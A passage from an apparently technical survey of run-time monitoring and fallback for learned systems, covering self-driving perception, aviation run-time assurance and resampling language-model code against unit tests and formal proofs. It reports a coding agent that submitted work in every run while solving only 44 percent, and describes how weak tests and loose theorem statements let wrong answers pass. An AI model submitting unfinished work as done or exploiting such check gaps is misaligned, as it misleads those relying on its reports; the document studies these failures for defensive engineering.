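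With illustrative values of 0.01 for *k* and 0.1 m for *b*, the detector is certain to find, at 42.8 m, only obstacles at least 0.53 m tall. It is certain to find an obstacle 0.4 m tall only within 30 m. Because the quality of the test limits the car's safe speed, the car in the braking example would have to slow to about 16.6 m/s to be sure of stopping for such an obstacle.

When the detector finds a dangerous obstacle that the learned system has missed, Perception Simplex can only bring the car to a full stop. The newer design first sends the violated limit to the learned system and requests another plan. If the new plan passes the same check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car stops. Bansal and colleagues do not compare this with a recovery block, but it has the same structure, with a second attempt by the primary before the fallback. The extra attempt does not weaken the safety guarantee,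 because every plan is checked.

Bansal and colleagues also let the safety layer use the learned system's lane detection, although certification standards forbid it to rely on unverifiable learned outputs. They justify this partly by saying that lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, meaning that neither passes information to the other. But both use the same sensor inputs, so they may still fail together, and how often they do cannot be determined from information flow alone. For example, both may fail if low sun dazzles a camera they share, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together on hard inputs.

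Another option is a fallback that works without the failed sensor. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway, with its position estimated from camera images by a neural network trained on clear mornings. In each of 20 runs, rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates immediately got worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway.

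Sinha and colleagues address this by having the controller prepare for a loss of vision before it happens. A delivery drone that has landed in a field, for example, is safe without any view of its surroundings, but one that loses its vision over a city and simply descends may come down in trees or on a road. The controller therefore follows only routes from which the drone could reach a safe landing place within a fixed number of steps, using just the instruments that would still work. This sometimes means a longer route when nothing is wrong. The method guarantees safety only with a chosen probability and for a limited time, and it needs trial runs in the new conditions to set the alarm that triggers the fallback.

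### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aircraft certification grades software from level A, for the most critical functions, down to level E, and requires more rigorous development at the higher levels. Sha notes that a level A autopilot already takes commands from a flight guidance system that is too complex to certify above level C. Aviation engineers call the general method run-time assurance, and ASTM International's standard F3269 covers it.

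Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, find compelling evidence that run-time assurance works in aviation, but they see difficulties when the complex function is a neural network. If the monitor, the switch and the fallback have to meet level A, current certification practice sets three conditions:

1. The learned function must itself meet at least level C.
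2. The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function, in all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail.

Engineers can in principle satisfy the third condition by isolating the monitor. Fenn and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can satisfy the other two. There is no agreed way to show that a neural network deserves level C. The second condition in effect requires a false acceptance rate *g* of zero, which is stricter than the one miss in 10,000 allowed in the example of the old flight-control program. At the start of 2023, European regulators and international standards bodies were still working on guidance for machine learning in aircraft, and their drafts dealt mainly with the development process, not with how to arrange the monitor and the fallback.

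A monitor can check the operating conditions instead of the outputs. If a vision system was trained to fly in good visibility, a separate sensor can measure visibility and trigger the fallback in fog. This works for hazards that someone has anticipated. Fenn and colleagues observe that many of the monitors available for unfamiliar inputs in general are themselves learned models. Such a monitor may be as hard to certify as the network it guards.

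## From 2017: deciding when to accept a perception model's output

A pedestrian detector has no complete specification and no easy way to check its answers. A program that could reliably determine from a picture whether the detector was right would itself be a better detector, and the designers would use it instead.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explain in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that breaking the definition of a pedestrian into parts does not help. A programmer could define a pedestrian as a head, a torso, arms and legs joined in the right way, but the program would then need definitions of a head and a leg in terms of pixels, which nobody has either. Programmers can write only partial rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. This rule would reject a 12-foot "pedestrian", but not a litter bin that the model has mistaken for a pedestrian.

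Engineers therefore look for indirect signs that an output is wrong. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes monitors that check whether a new input, or the model's response to it, resembles what occurred in training. Such a monitor can miss an error on a familiar input or flag a correct output because the input is unfamiliar.

### The model's own confidence

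A classifier calculates a raw score *z* for each class, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If the scores are 2 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for neither, the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest share, 0.67, is the model's confidence in its answer, and the simplest monitor rejects any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. A related measure is the entropy, −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, which is zero when one class has a share of 1 and highest when all the shares are equal. Here it is 0.83, out of a maximum of 1.10.

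This check takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated the confidence, but it accepts every mistake the model makes with high confidence. Ferreira and colleagues point out that softmax only rescales the scores and often gives overconfident results. The shares add up to 1 even when the picture shows a dog and the model has no class for dogs. An object detector also gives a confidence only for the objects it reports, so there is none to check for a pedestrian it misses.

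Monte Carlo dropout takes more computation to measure uncertainty. It runs the network many times on the same input, with different neurons switched off at random. In an example by Cheng and colleagues, 10 of 100 runs deviate from the rest, which gives a certainty of 90 percent. But all the runs come from one trained network, so a mistake the network has learned thoroughly may appear in nearly all of them.

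### Inputs unlike the training data

A novelty monitor measures how far an input lies from the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple one built for aircraft camera images. The monitor measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each training image and fits a curve to the distribution of each property. In operation, it rejects an image if any of the four values is in the extreme tails of its curve.

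Other monitors use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them. It usually rebuilds images less accurately when they are unlike those it was trained on, so the monitor rejects an image if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original.

Both methods accept wrong outputs when the input looks ordinary. A pedestrian half hidden by a parked car on a clear day may not noticeably change the image's brightness or amount of edges. An autoencoder is more likely to detect unfamiliar content, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features. The autoencoder may therefore reproduce an image well even when the monitored model's output is wrong.

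### Inside the network

An activation monitor examines the values of a network's neurons as the network processes an input. One common type records each neuron's range of values over the training examples that the network got right. Suppose that for correct pedestrian detections one neuron ranged from 3 to 7 and another from 0 to 2. If a new detection gives 5 and 4, the monitor rejects it because the second value is out of range. A more compact type stores only which neurons were on for each example, and rejects any pattern that did not occur in training.

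These monitors accept a wrong output if its activations resemble those of a correct one. If a life-size photograph of a person on a bus produces the same activations as a real pedestrian, the monitor accepts the detection. Results also depend on which layer the designers monitor, and Ferreira and colleagues found no settled guidance on choosing one. *TRIM* (2026), which monitors three-dimensional object detection from lidar, reports that the early layers of such detectors are more informative than the last ones because they keep finer spatial detail.

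### Consistency over time and with physical limits

In a video, a monitor can compare each output with the previous ones and raise an alarm if an object repeatedly disappears and reappears, changes from a car to a pedestrian, or moves impossibly fast. At 30 frames a second, a pedestrian who shifts by a metre from one frame to the next would be running at 30 m/s. Some monitors also learn the normal size of the box around an object in each part of the picture.

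These are modern versions of the range and rate checks from the 1970s, and they also accept steady errors. If the detector misses the same pedestrian in every frame, its output doesn't flicker or jump, so the checks accept it.

### Another sensor

A lidar can check a camera model's output by measuring whether there is a surface where the model reports one. A second camera can also help, since if the model finds an object in only one of two similar views, it may have missed it in the other. Ferreira and colleagues consider these comparisons very powerful for questions of geometry but not of meaning, so a lidar check would accept the model's output even if it had mistaken a pedestrian for a post.

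A different source of information can sometimes check the meaning too. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that transmits its state by radio, so that a car can compare the signal with its camera model's output. But this requires traffic lights with transmitters, and *TRIM* notes that adding sensors to a car purely for monitoring is not always worth the cost.

### Setting the threshold

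Most of these monitors produce a number, and a designer has to choose the threshold at which the system refuses an output. Machine-learning researchers call a model with such a rule a selective classifier. The threshold works as the acceptance test of a recovery block, and whatever handles the refused inputs is the alternate, though researchers do not usually call the arrangement a recovery block.

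Suppose a model gets 5 percent of 10,000 inputs wrong. Its monitor catches 80 percent of the wrong outputs and rejects 10 percent of the right ones, so *g* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.1.

| | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 8,550 | 950 | 9,500 |
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 8,650 | 1,350 | 10,000 |

Coverage, the share of inputs on which the system accepts the model's output, is 86.5 percent. The error rate falls from 5 percent across all outputs to about 1.2 percent among accepted ones, but 950 of the 1,350 fallbacks are unnecessary. If the monitor's rates stay the same, the share of unnecessary fallbacks rises as the model improves. With a model that is wrong on only 0.5 percent of inputs, 995 of 1,035 fallbacks would be unnecessary.

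To set the threshold, a designer needs labelled data that was not used in training, because a model is usually more accurate and more confident on examples it was trained on. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) used the following procedure on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the labels of the held-out images.
2. For each threshold, count how many held-out answers it accepts and how many of those are wrong.
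3. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate among accepted answers. The limit allows for the small sample and for the number of thresholds tried, since one of many may look good by luck.
4. Choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this limit below the target.

The target was an error rate of at most 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The best entropy threshold accepted 846 of 1,000 held-out answers, of which 15, or 1.8 percent, were wrong. The upper confidence limit was 4.0 percent because the study compared 315 rules. On 10,000 new images, the same threshold accepted 8,482 answers, of which 174, or 2.1 percent, were wrong. The model made 708 errors on these images, so *g* was 0.25 and *r* was 0.11, close to the invented figures above.

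A stricter threshold lowers *g* but also reduces coverage. The counts for entropy on the same 10,000 images show how quickly that loss grows.

| Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Errors among accepted answers | *g* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 708 | 7.1% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 281 | 3.1% | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 98 | 1.2% | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 70% | 43 | 0.6% | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 8 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 0.46 |

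The system has to reject the answers for half of all images, including nearly half of the correct answers, to miss only about one error in a hundred.

Gogulapati also tested the distance between an image's features inside the network and the average features of its predicted class. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 92 percent of the time, but a greater distance only 82 percent of the time. Adding distance to the confidence measures made them worse, raising the number of accepted errors at 50 percent coverage from 8 to 34.

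This experiment used a single training run on one set of clean images, with a deliberately simple distance measure. However, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that careful evaluations have rarely found elaborate scores better than simple confidence at detecting a model's mistakes. It also cites a comparison on medical images under changed conditions, in which no single score was consistently best.

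### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. One checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits for a normal landing, one was the novelty monitor described earlier, and one checked the network's activations. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the network had not seen in training. The percentages below are calculated from their published rates.

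| Monitors | Wrong outputs refused | Right outputs refused | Coverage | Errors among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| Position | 23% | 20% | 80% | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 20% | 19% | 81% | 19.9% |
| Activation | 20% | 8% | 89% | 18.1% |
| Position and activation | 37% | 25% | 72% | 17.6% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 59% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected outputs at random would reject the same proportion of correct and incorrect outputs, so the error rate among accepted outputs would stay at 20.2 percent. The position and novelty monitors do little better. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since all three together catch more errors than any pair. But adding the novelty monitor to the other two lowers coverage by another 13 percentage points without making the accepted outputs any more accurate.

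The monitors were simple, chosen to illustrate the three types. A detection counted as wrong unless its box closely matched the true outline of the runway, so some errors were small inaccuracies. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with such monitors are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

### Proving that a test is good

A flight-control designer would want a far lower *g* than any in these experiments, and would need evidence for it. Suppose the designer claims that *g* is below 0.001. If *g* were exactly 0.001, the test would catch *n* independent wrong outputs in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent once *n* reaches 2,995. The designer therefore needs about 3,000 wrong outputs, all caught, to make the claim with 95 percent confidence, or about 4,700 if the test misses one.

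As a general rule, showing that a failure probability is below *p* takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*). For an acceptance test, each trial has to be a wrong output, so a more accurate model needs more labelled inputs to validate its test. Showing a probability below 0.1 percent takes 3,000 wrong outputs, which requires about 60,000 labelled inputs if the model is wrong 5 percent of the time and 600,000 if it is wrong 0.5 percent of the time. Gogulapati's 10,000 test images contained 708 errors, so even a monitor that caught every one would have shown only that *g* was below about 0.4 percent.

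The trials also have to be independent. If a detector overlooks the same pedestrian in 300 consecutive frames, that is closer to one trial than to 300. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that frames taken less than a metre apart are probably highly correlated. On that basis, they estimate that directly proving a car's perception is safer than a human driver's would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames and cost more than a trillion euros.

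This evidence applies only to the conditions that produced it, as did the good service record of Ariane 4's software. If the 3,000 wrong outputs came from summer driving, they provide no guarantee about snow, where the model may make different mistakes that the test misses every time. The designer also needs a new sample after retraining the model, because the new version makes new mistakes.

### When conditions change

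Changed conditions often make a model less accurate and its monitor less effective. Dario and colleagues added noise, blur, fog and other defects to their runway images. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 82 percent of images. The activation monitor rejected 6 percent of those wrong outputs but 46 percent of the right ones, so it did worse than rejecting outputs at random.

The novelty monitor caught every error under the same noise, but only by rejecting every image. Under the lightest noise, it still rejected 99.8 percent of images, although the detector was right on two thirds. The monitor also missed most errors under a medium level of a blur that resembles frosted glass. The detector was wrong on 39 percent of these images, and the monitor rejected 16 percent of the wrong outputs and 22 percent of the right ones. The blur evidently made the runway harder to detect without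 moving the four image properties far enough from their usual range to trigger a rejection.

Confidence fails in the same way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for geospatial images on increasingly distorted inputs. On clean images, refusing the least confident 10 percent of answers improved accuracy. This improvement shrank to nothing as the distortion grew. For the most overconfident models, refusing those answers lowered accuracy, because they were right more often than the accepted ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found a similar problem in cancer detection when the test images came from a different hospital system.

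Adjusting the confidence figures does not fix this. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a constant so that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* found that this made the figures more accurate but did not bring the model closer to the ideal of refusing its wrong answers first. Rescaling hardly changes how the answers rank by confidence, and that ranking determines which ones the model refuses first.

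A separate monitor can detect the change. Cheng and colleagues describe one method, which compares the mix of classes in the model's most recent outputs with the mix over a longer period. A sudden fall in the number of pedestrians might mean that the car has left the city, or that the camera is dirty. Either way, the old estimate of *g* may no longer hold. This monitor needs many outputs to detect a change, so it cannot protect the system from the first few mistakes.

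### Two classifiers that agree

Designers can also accept an answer only when two separately built models agree on it. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tried this with networks that read handwritten digits. On 10,000 test images, one network made 42 mistakes and a variant with different numerical precision made 49. The two gave the same wrong digit on 21 images. If their mistakes had been independent, both would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one image.

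The second network therefore has a *g* of 0.5 as an acceptance test for the first. The networks disagreed on 46 images, and the first was right on 25 of those, so *r* is only 0.0025. This test refuses few answers but misses half the errors. Replacing the second network with one of a simpler and quite different design, which made 151 mistakes, reduced the shared errors from 21 to 17 but raised the number of right answers refused from 25 to 127.

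Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between networks' failures, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always fail together. The correlation was close to 0.6 even when the networks had separate training data and different designs. If each of two such networks fails on 1 percent of inputs, both fail on about 0.6 percent, compared with 0.01 percent if their failures were independent. The second network is wrong on about 60 percent of the inputs on which the first fails. Eckhardt and Lee's model of hard and easy inputs, devised for human programmers, would also explain this pattern.

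If the two networks failed independently, a designer could show that the pair fails less than once in a million inputs by showing that each network fails less than once in a thousand. This would take about 3,700 labelled inputs per network, instead of 3 million for the pair. But if their failures have a correlation of 0.6, two networks that each fail once in a thousand inputs fail together about 600 times in a million.

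Gottschalk and colleagues could train the correlation down to zero, but this made the individual networks less accurate. They also gave the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors. This reduced the correlation more efficiently, but the networks were still far from independent. These were small academic tasks, so the exact figures may not carry over to road scenes.

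The way the system combines the two models also affects which errors it makes. If either detector can trigger the brakes, the car misses a pedestrian only when both detectors do, but it brakes for false alarms from either one. If both must agree, there are fewer false alarms and more missed pedestrians. Two detectors may agree about a car and disagree about a pedestrian in the same picture. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) therefore proposes measures that assess such systems object by object, and tests them on images from a driving simulator.

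Doran and Reif also tried changing the input, as in Ammann and Knight's retry block. One network had misclassified 11 images of the digit 8, but it classified each one correctly after some rotation. However, rotation can change the meaning of the input, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9.

### What to fall back on

The monitor reduces total errors only if the fallback is wrong less often than the model on the inputs the monitor refuses. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the model was wrong on 400 of the 1,350 refused inputs, so the fallback's error rate on those inputs must be below about 30 percent. A fallback with a low average error rate may still exceed that, because the refused inputs include most of the hard ones.

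When a model fails because data are missing, the fallback can be a model that does not need them. Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025) describe such a system in *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*. The payments company Trustly estimates fraud risk from data held by customers' banks. For each group of data that might be unavailable, it trains another model without that group. If the other models cannot be reached, the main application uses a small model built into it. Polleti and colleagues do not call this a recovery block, but it has the same series of progressively poorer alternates.

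By the company's account, the worst of the ordinary fallback models scored about 9 percent lower than the main model on a standard measure of fraud detection. The last resort scored 58 percent lower but handled fewer than one payment in ten million. Time limits the number of attempts. If an answer is due within 300 milliseconds and each attempt may take 100, three failed attempts leave no time for a fallback. Polleti and colleagues suggest running a fallback model alongside the main one for the most valuable payments, much as Kim and Welch ran both alternates at once. The system switches models only when data are missing or a reply is late, so it cannot catch a wrong score that arrives on time from data that appear sound.

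With camera images, the system can sometimes repair the input, for example by removing haze, and run the model again. It can also give a less specific answer. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a model that cannot distinguish a car from a truck could report a vehicle. Salay and Czarnecki propose treating any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian when pedestrian detection is uncertain. This cautious rule makes the car treat some litter bins as pedestrians, so applying it all the time would be impractical. The rule does not help if the detector misclassifies a pedestrian as a post with high confidence, because the system applies it only when the detection is uncertain.

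A person can take over when there is time. Someone who needs a minute for each of the 1,350 refused inputs would work for 22.5 hours, nearly 16 of them on answers that were already right. In a moving car, the driver may not react quickly enough, and Ferreira and colleagues note that an emergency stop can itself be dangerous on a motorway. Frequent false alarms make stopping even less practical, since a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would cause about three unnecessary refusals every second at the example's rates. A designer could require several refusals in a row before braking, but the car would then travel further before it reacted to a real error.

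Refused inputs are also useful for improving the model later. Salay and Czarnecki recommend collecting the low-confidence cases for people to analyse and add to the data set. This collection misses confident mistakes, just as the error log of the original recovery block missed false acceptances.

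## From 2021: checking and retrying a language model's output

A language model's output is easier to check than a pedestrian detector's when the output is a computer program, because a computer can run the program and test the result. In 2021, two research groups published HumanEval and MBPP, collections of short programming problems with unit tests. Each unit test runs a program on a fixed input and compares its output with the right answer. The groups wanted to measure models, but a system can also run such tests during operation and have the model generate another program if a test fails.

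A language model's output is partly random, so running it again usually produces a different program, and the input does not have to be changed as it is in a retry block. Researchers call this resampling. It has the same structure as a recovery block, with one model as the primary and all the alternates, though researchers do not usually make the comparison. Restoring the earlier state is easy because the system only has to discard the failed text.

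The acceptance test has to come from outside the model, because a model may submit work whether or not it is correct. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reports on 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every one of its runs but solved the task in only 44 percent of them, according to an external check.

### Five checks on one small program

Suppose someone asks a model for a program that finds the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle number once the list is sorted, or halfway between the two middle numbers if the list has an even number of items. The table lists five checks that don't need a second model, roughly from weakest to strongest, with invented examples.

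| Check | Wrong program it rejects | Wrong program it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Format: the reply contains one program with the right name | An explanation of medians with no program | One that returns the largest number |
| Types and compilation: the program takes a list of numbers and returns a number | One that returns the word "two" | One that returns the average |
| Unit tests: 1, 2, 9 gives 2, and 7, 4, 5 gives 5 | One that returns the average | One that returns the upper of the two middle numbers |
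| Comparison with a trusted program on 100,000 random lists of numbers below 1,000 | One that returns the upper of the two middle numbers | One that fails when the two middle numbers are too large to add |
| Formal proof that at least half the numbers are no larger than the result, and at least half no smaller | One that fails when the two middle numbers are too large to add | One that returns the lower of the two middle numbers |

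A format check confirms only that other software can read the reply. A compiler examines the whole program, including parts that no test would reach, but it checks only the types of values, not whether the values are right.

Unit tests check values, but only for the inputs that somebody chose. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which set out to strengthen such tests, distinguishes coverage gaps, where no test runs the changed code, from semantic blind spots, where the tests run it but accept an answer that is only superficially right. It worked on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model has to write a patch (a change to the code) that passes the tests the project's developers wrote for their own fix. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed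 before, about a fifth.

Stricter tests can also reject correct code. Before that count, the researchers had found 53 problems whose new tests required some detail specific to the developers' own patch, and they had to revise or remove those tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a similar case with MBPP. An extended set of tests rejected 15.3 percent of a model's programs after the original tests had passed them, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong.

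Comparison with a trusted program can cover far more inputs, because nobody has to work out the right answers by hand. The trusted program must already exist, so this method suits a model that is making existing code faster or translating it into another language. It cannot detect errors that the trusted program shares, and Gupta and Joshi report that 11 percent of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong.

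Mathematics problems with a known final answer are simpler to check, but checkers still make mistakes. A checker that compares text will reject "0.5" if the reference answer is "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, which is consistent with a tolerance of one part in 10,000.

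### Proving the wrong theorem

A formal proof covers every input. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel verifies each step. A proof about the median program rules out the failure with large numbers if it models how the machine does arithmetic.

The kernel does not check that the theorem is the intended one. For the list 1, 2, 3, 10, the median is 2.5, but 2 also satisfies the condition in the table, since two of the four numbers are no larger than 2 and three are no smaller. A program that returns 2 can therefore have a valid proof. The proof misses the error because the condition is too loose, while a single unit test on that list would catch it, even though testing is a much weaker kind of check.

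Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such mismatches in five collections of Lean problems and their variants. Their automatic checkers raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a mechanical demonstration of an error, such as a counterexample to the theorem. These counts do not give an error rate because several of the files were copies of one another.

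Some of the mistakes come from Lean's conventions. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula with a subtraction may not have its usual meaning. Other mistakes come from contradictory assumptions. One problem about the smallest period of a repeating sequence assumed that no smaller number was a period. But zero trivially counts as a period, so this assumption could never hold. Because anything follows from a contradiction, a model could prove the theorem without solving the problem.

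*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check for contradictory assumptions in a formal theorem statement. The check replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. The researchers added the check after a statement with this flaw passed their comparison with the original text.

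Real mathematical projects have the same difficulty. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a Lean proof that at first assumed some results from earlier publications. The researchers had an AI agent spend several hours trying to break them, and it found two errors. One result was wrong in the original publication, and the other did not match its source. The researchers then proved the borrowed results in Lean one by one, but they note that such a proof shows only that a result is true as formalized.

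For ordinary software, writing the condition is the hard part. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. One problem concerns a chart that cuts off part of its data. The specification requires every data point to lie inside the chart's bounds and each side of the bounds to touch a point. Without the second requirement, bounds a thousand times too large would pass.

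Ma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, on these problems. About a quarter of its patches that passed every test still had flaws. When the researchers gave the model a correct formal specification, the share of problems it solved rose from 85.0 to 95.1 percent. When the model had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one, and only 56 percent of its specifications passed an audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour, as the condition for the median does.

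A specification can itself be tested. Ma and colleagues required theirs to accept the corrected code and reject the original buggy code. They also made small deliberate changes to the corrected code, one at a time, and checked that the specification rejected nearly all of the altered versions. This gives some evidence about the false acceptance rate *g*, although small artificial changes may be easier to detect than a model's own mistakes. No test can prove that a specification matches what a person meant by an informal request, a gap that Melliar-Smith pointed out in 1983.

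### How many accepted answers are right

Let *p* be the probability that one attempt is right. An attempt is right and passes the test with probability *p*(1 − *r*), and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − *p*)*g*. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*g*)

For a test with *g* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.05, the share of accepted answers that are right depends heavily on the task. On an easy task, where *p* is 0.6, the share is 0.57 / 0.61, or 93 percent. On a hard task, where *p* is 0.05, it is 0.0475 / 0.1425, or 33 percent. The test's error rates are the same in both cases, but on the hard task the test receives 19 wrong answers for every right one.

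This share stays the same for any one task when the system retries, as long as the attempts are independent and the rates don't change. But retrying changes the mix of tasks that end with an accepted answer. The table shows the expected results for 2,000 easy tasks and 2,000 hard ones when the system stops at the first answer that passes.

| Attempts allowed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Tasks with no answer | Share of accepted answers that are right |
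|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,235 | 270 | 2,495 | 82% |
| 3 | 2,004 | 616 | 1,380 | 76% |
| 10 | 2,392 | 1,178 | 430 | 67% |
| Unlimited | 2,536 | 1,464 | 0 | 63% |

After one attempt, most accepted answers are for easy tasks. By the tenth attempt, the system has an answer for almost every easy task and is working almost entirely on hard ones, where two out of three accepted answers are wrong. Removing the ten-attempt limit adds 144 right answers and 286 wrong ones.

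Whether retrying is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does as much harm as a right answer does good, the best limit in this example is four attempts. If it does four times as much harm, the system should try only once.

On hard tasks, reducing *g* helps much more than reducing *r*. Cutting *g* from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the share of right answers from 33 to 83 percent. Cutting *r* from 0.05 to zero raises it only to 34 percent, because a system that rejects a right answer can try again. This holds only if false rejections are random. If the test rejects every right answer to some task, as the sort test did with rounded sums, it can accept only wrong answers.

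### Experiments with imperfect tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured these effects on HumanEval. They generated at least 200 programs per problem with each model, used the original unit tests as the acceptance test, and used a much larger set of tests to judge whether programs were actually correct. One program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

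Stroebl and colleagues gave each accepted right answer a value of 1 and each accepted wrong answer a penalty of 0 to 8. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if computing was free. At a high enough penalty, it was better not to try at all. The share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts because, as the table shows, the models solved easy problems almost at once and had mostly hard ones left. The rise was much more gradual for some models, and the researchers could not explain why.

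They also found that a weak model cannot match a strong one, however many times it tries, if the strong model's first answer is right more often than the weak model's accepted answers are. Their experiment used short problems, models from 2024 or earlier, and tests that they assumed never rejected a right answer, so the exact limits on attempts may not apply to current systems.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) concludes from the same arithmetic that needing many attempts is a warning that the accepted answer may be wrong. Suppose *g* is 0.01 and the test never rejects a right answer. If one attempt in 10 passes, about 9 percent of the passing answers are wrong. If only one in 50 passes, about half are. When human experts rechecked accepted answers, the share that were wrong did rise with the number of attempts needed.

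The largest follow-up is by Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, who analysed published answers from 26 models and 175 agent systems. His formula for the probability of ending with a right answer after up to *N* attempts, for one task, is

(*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

where *a* is *p*(1 − *r*) and *s* is the probability that an attempt passes at all, right or wrong. The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the second is the probability that at least one attempt passes. More attempts push the second factor towards 1 and leave the first where it was.

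Iyengar's data also show why relying on an average *p* is unsafe. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solved a set of mathematics problems on 27 percent of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96 percent of the time. The actual figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for separate programs written by human programmers, rather than repeated attempts by a model.

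The false acceptance rate, *g*, depends on the model as well as the test. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5 percent of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o, a much stronger one. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' accepted answers were wrong more often. The two results are compatible because Iyengar measured the share of wrong answers that were accepted, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Suppose the weak model is right on 10 percent of attempts and the strong one on 90 percent. With Iyengar's values of *g* and no false rejections, 88 percent of the weak model's accepted answers are right, compared with 97 percent of the strong model's. The strong model is still the better choice, but each of its wrong answers is about 20 times as likely to pass the test.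 A team that installs a better model therefore has to measure *g* again.

With only one attempt, a test cannot increase the number of tasks solved, and it lowers that number if it rejects correct answers. In Iyengar's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a software agent solved 32.5 percent of problems on its first attempt. Filtering its patches through a learned verifier reduced this to 25.1 percent, which implies that the verifier rejected about 23 percent of the correct patches (*r* ≈ 0.23). The comparison counts a refusal as no better than a wrong patch, so a team that considers wrong patches worse might still prefer the filter. With two attempts, a lenient threshold worked best, and with four or more, a stricter one did.

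Iyengar proposes choosing the number of attempts and the strictness of the test from a small labelled trial, typically with 8 to 64 attempts per task. On new tasks, the settings chosen this way came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule he tried, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The method requires someone to label the trial, and the result holds only for tasks like those in it.

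False acceptances can help in one unusual case, when a system has a fixed number of attempts to divide among many problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) studied this case. A system that keeps trying each problem until something passes can waste most of its attempts on the hard ones. A false acceptance makes it move on, so it may solve more problems in total, though it also returns some wrong answers.

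### How often benchmark tests are faulty

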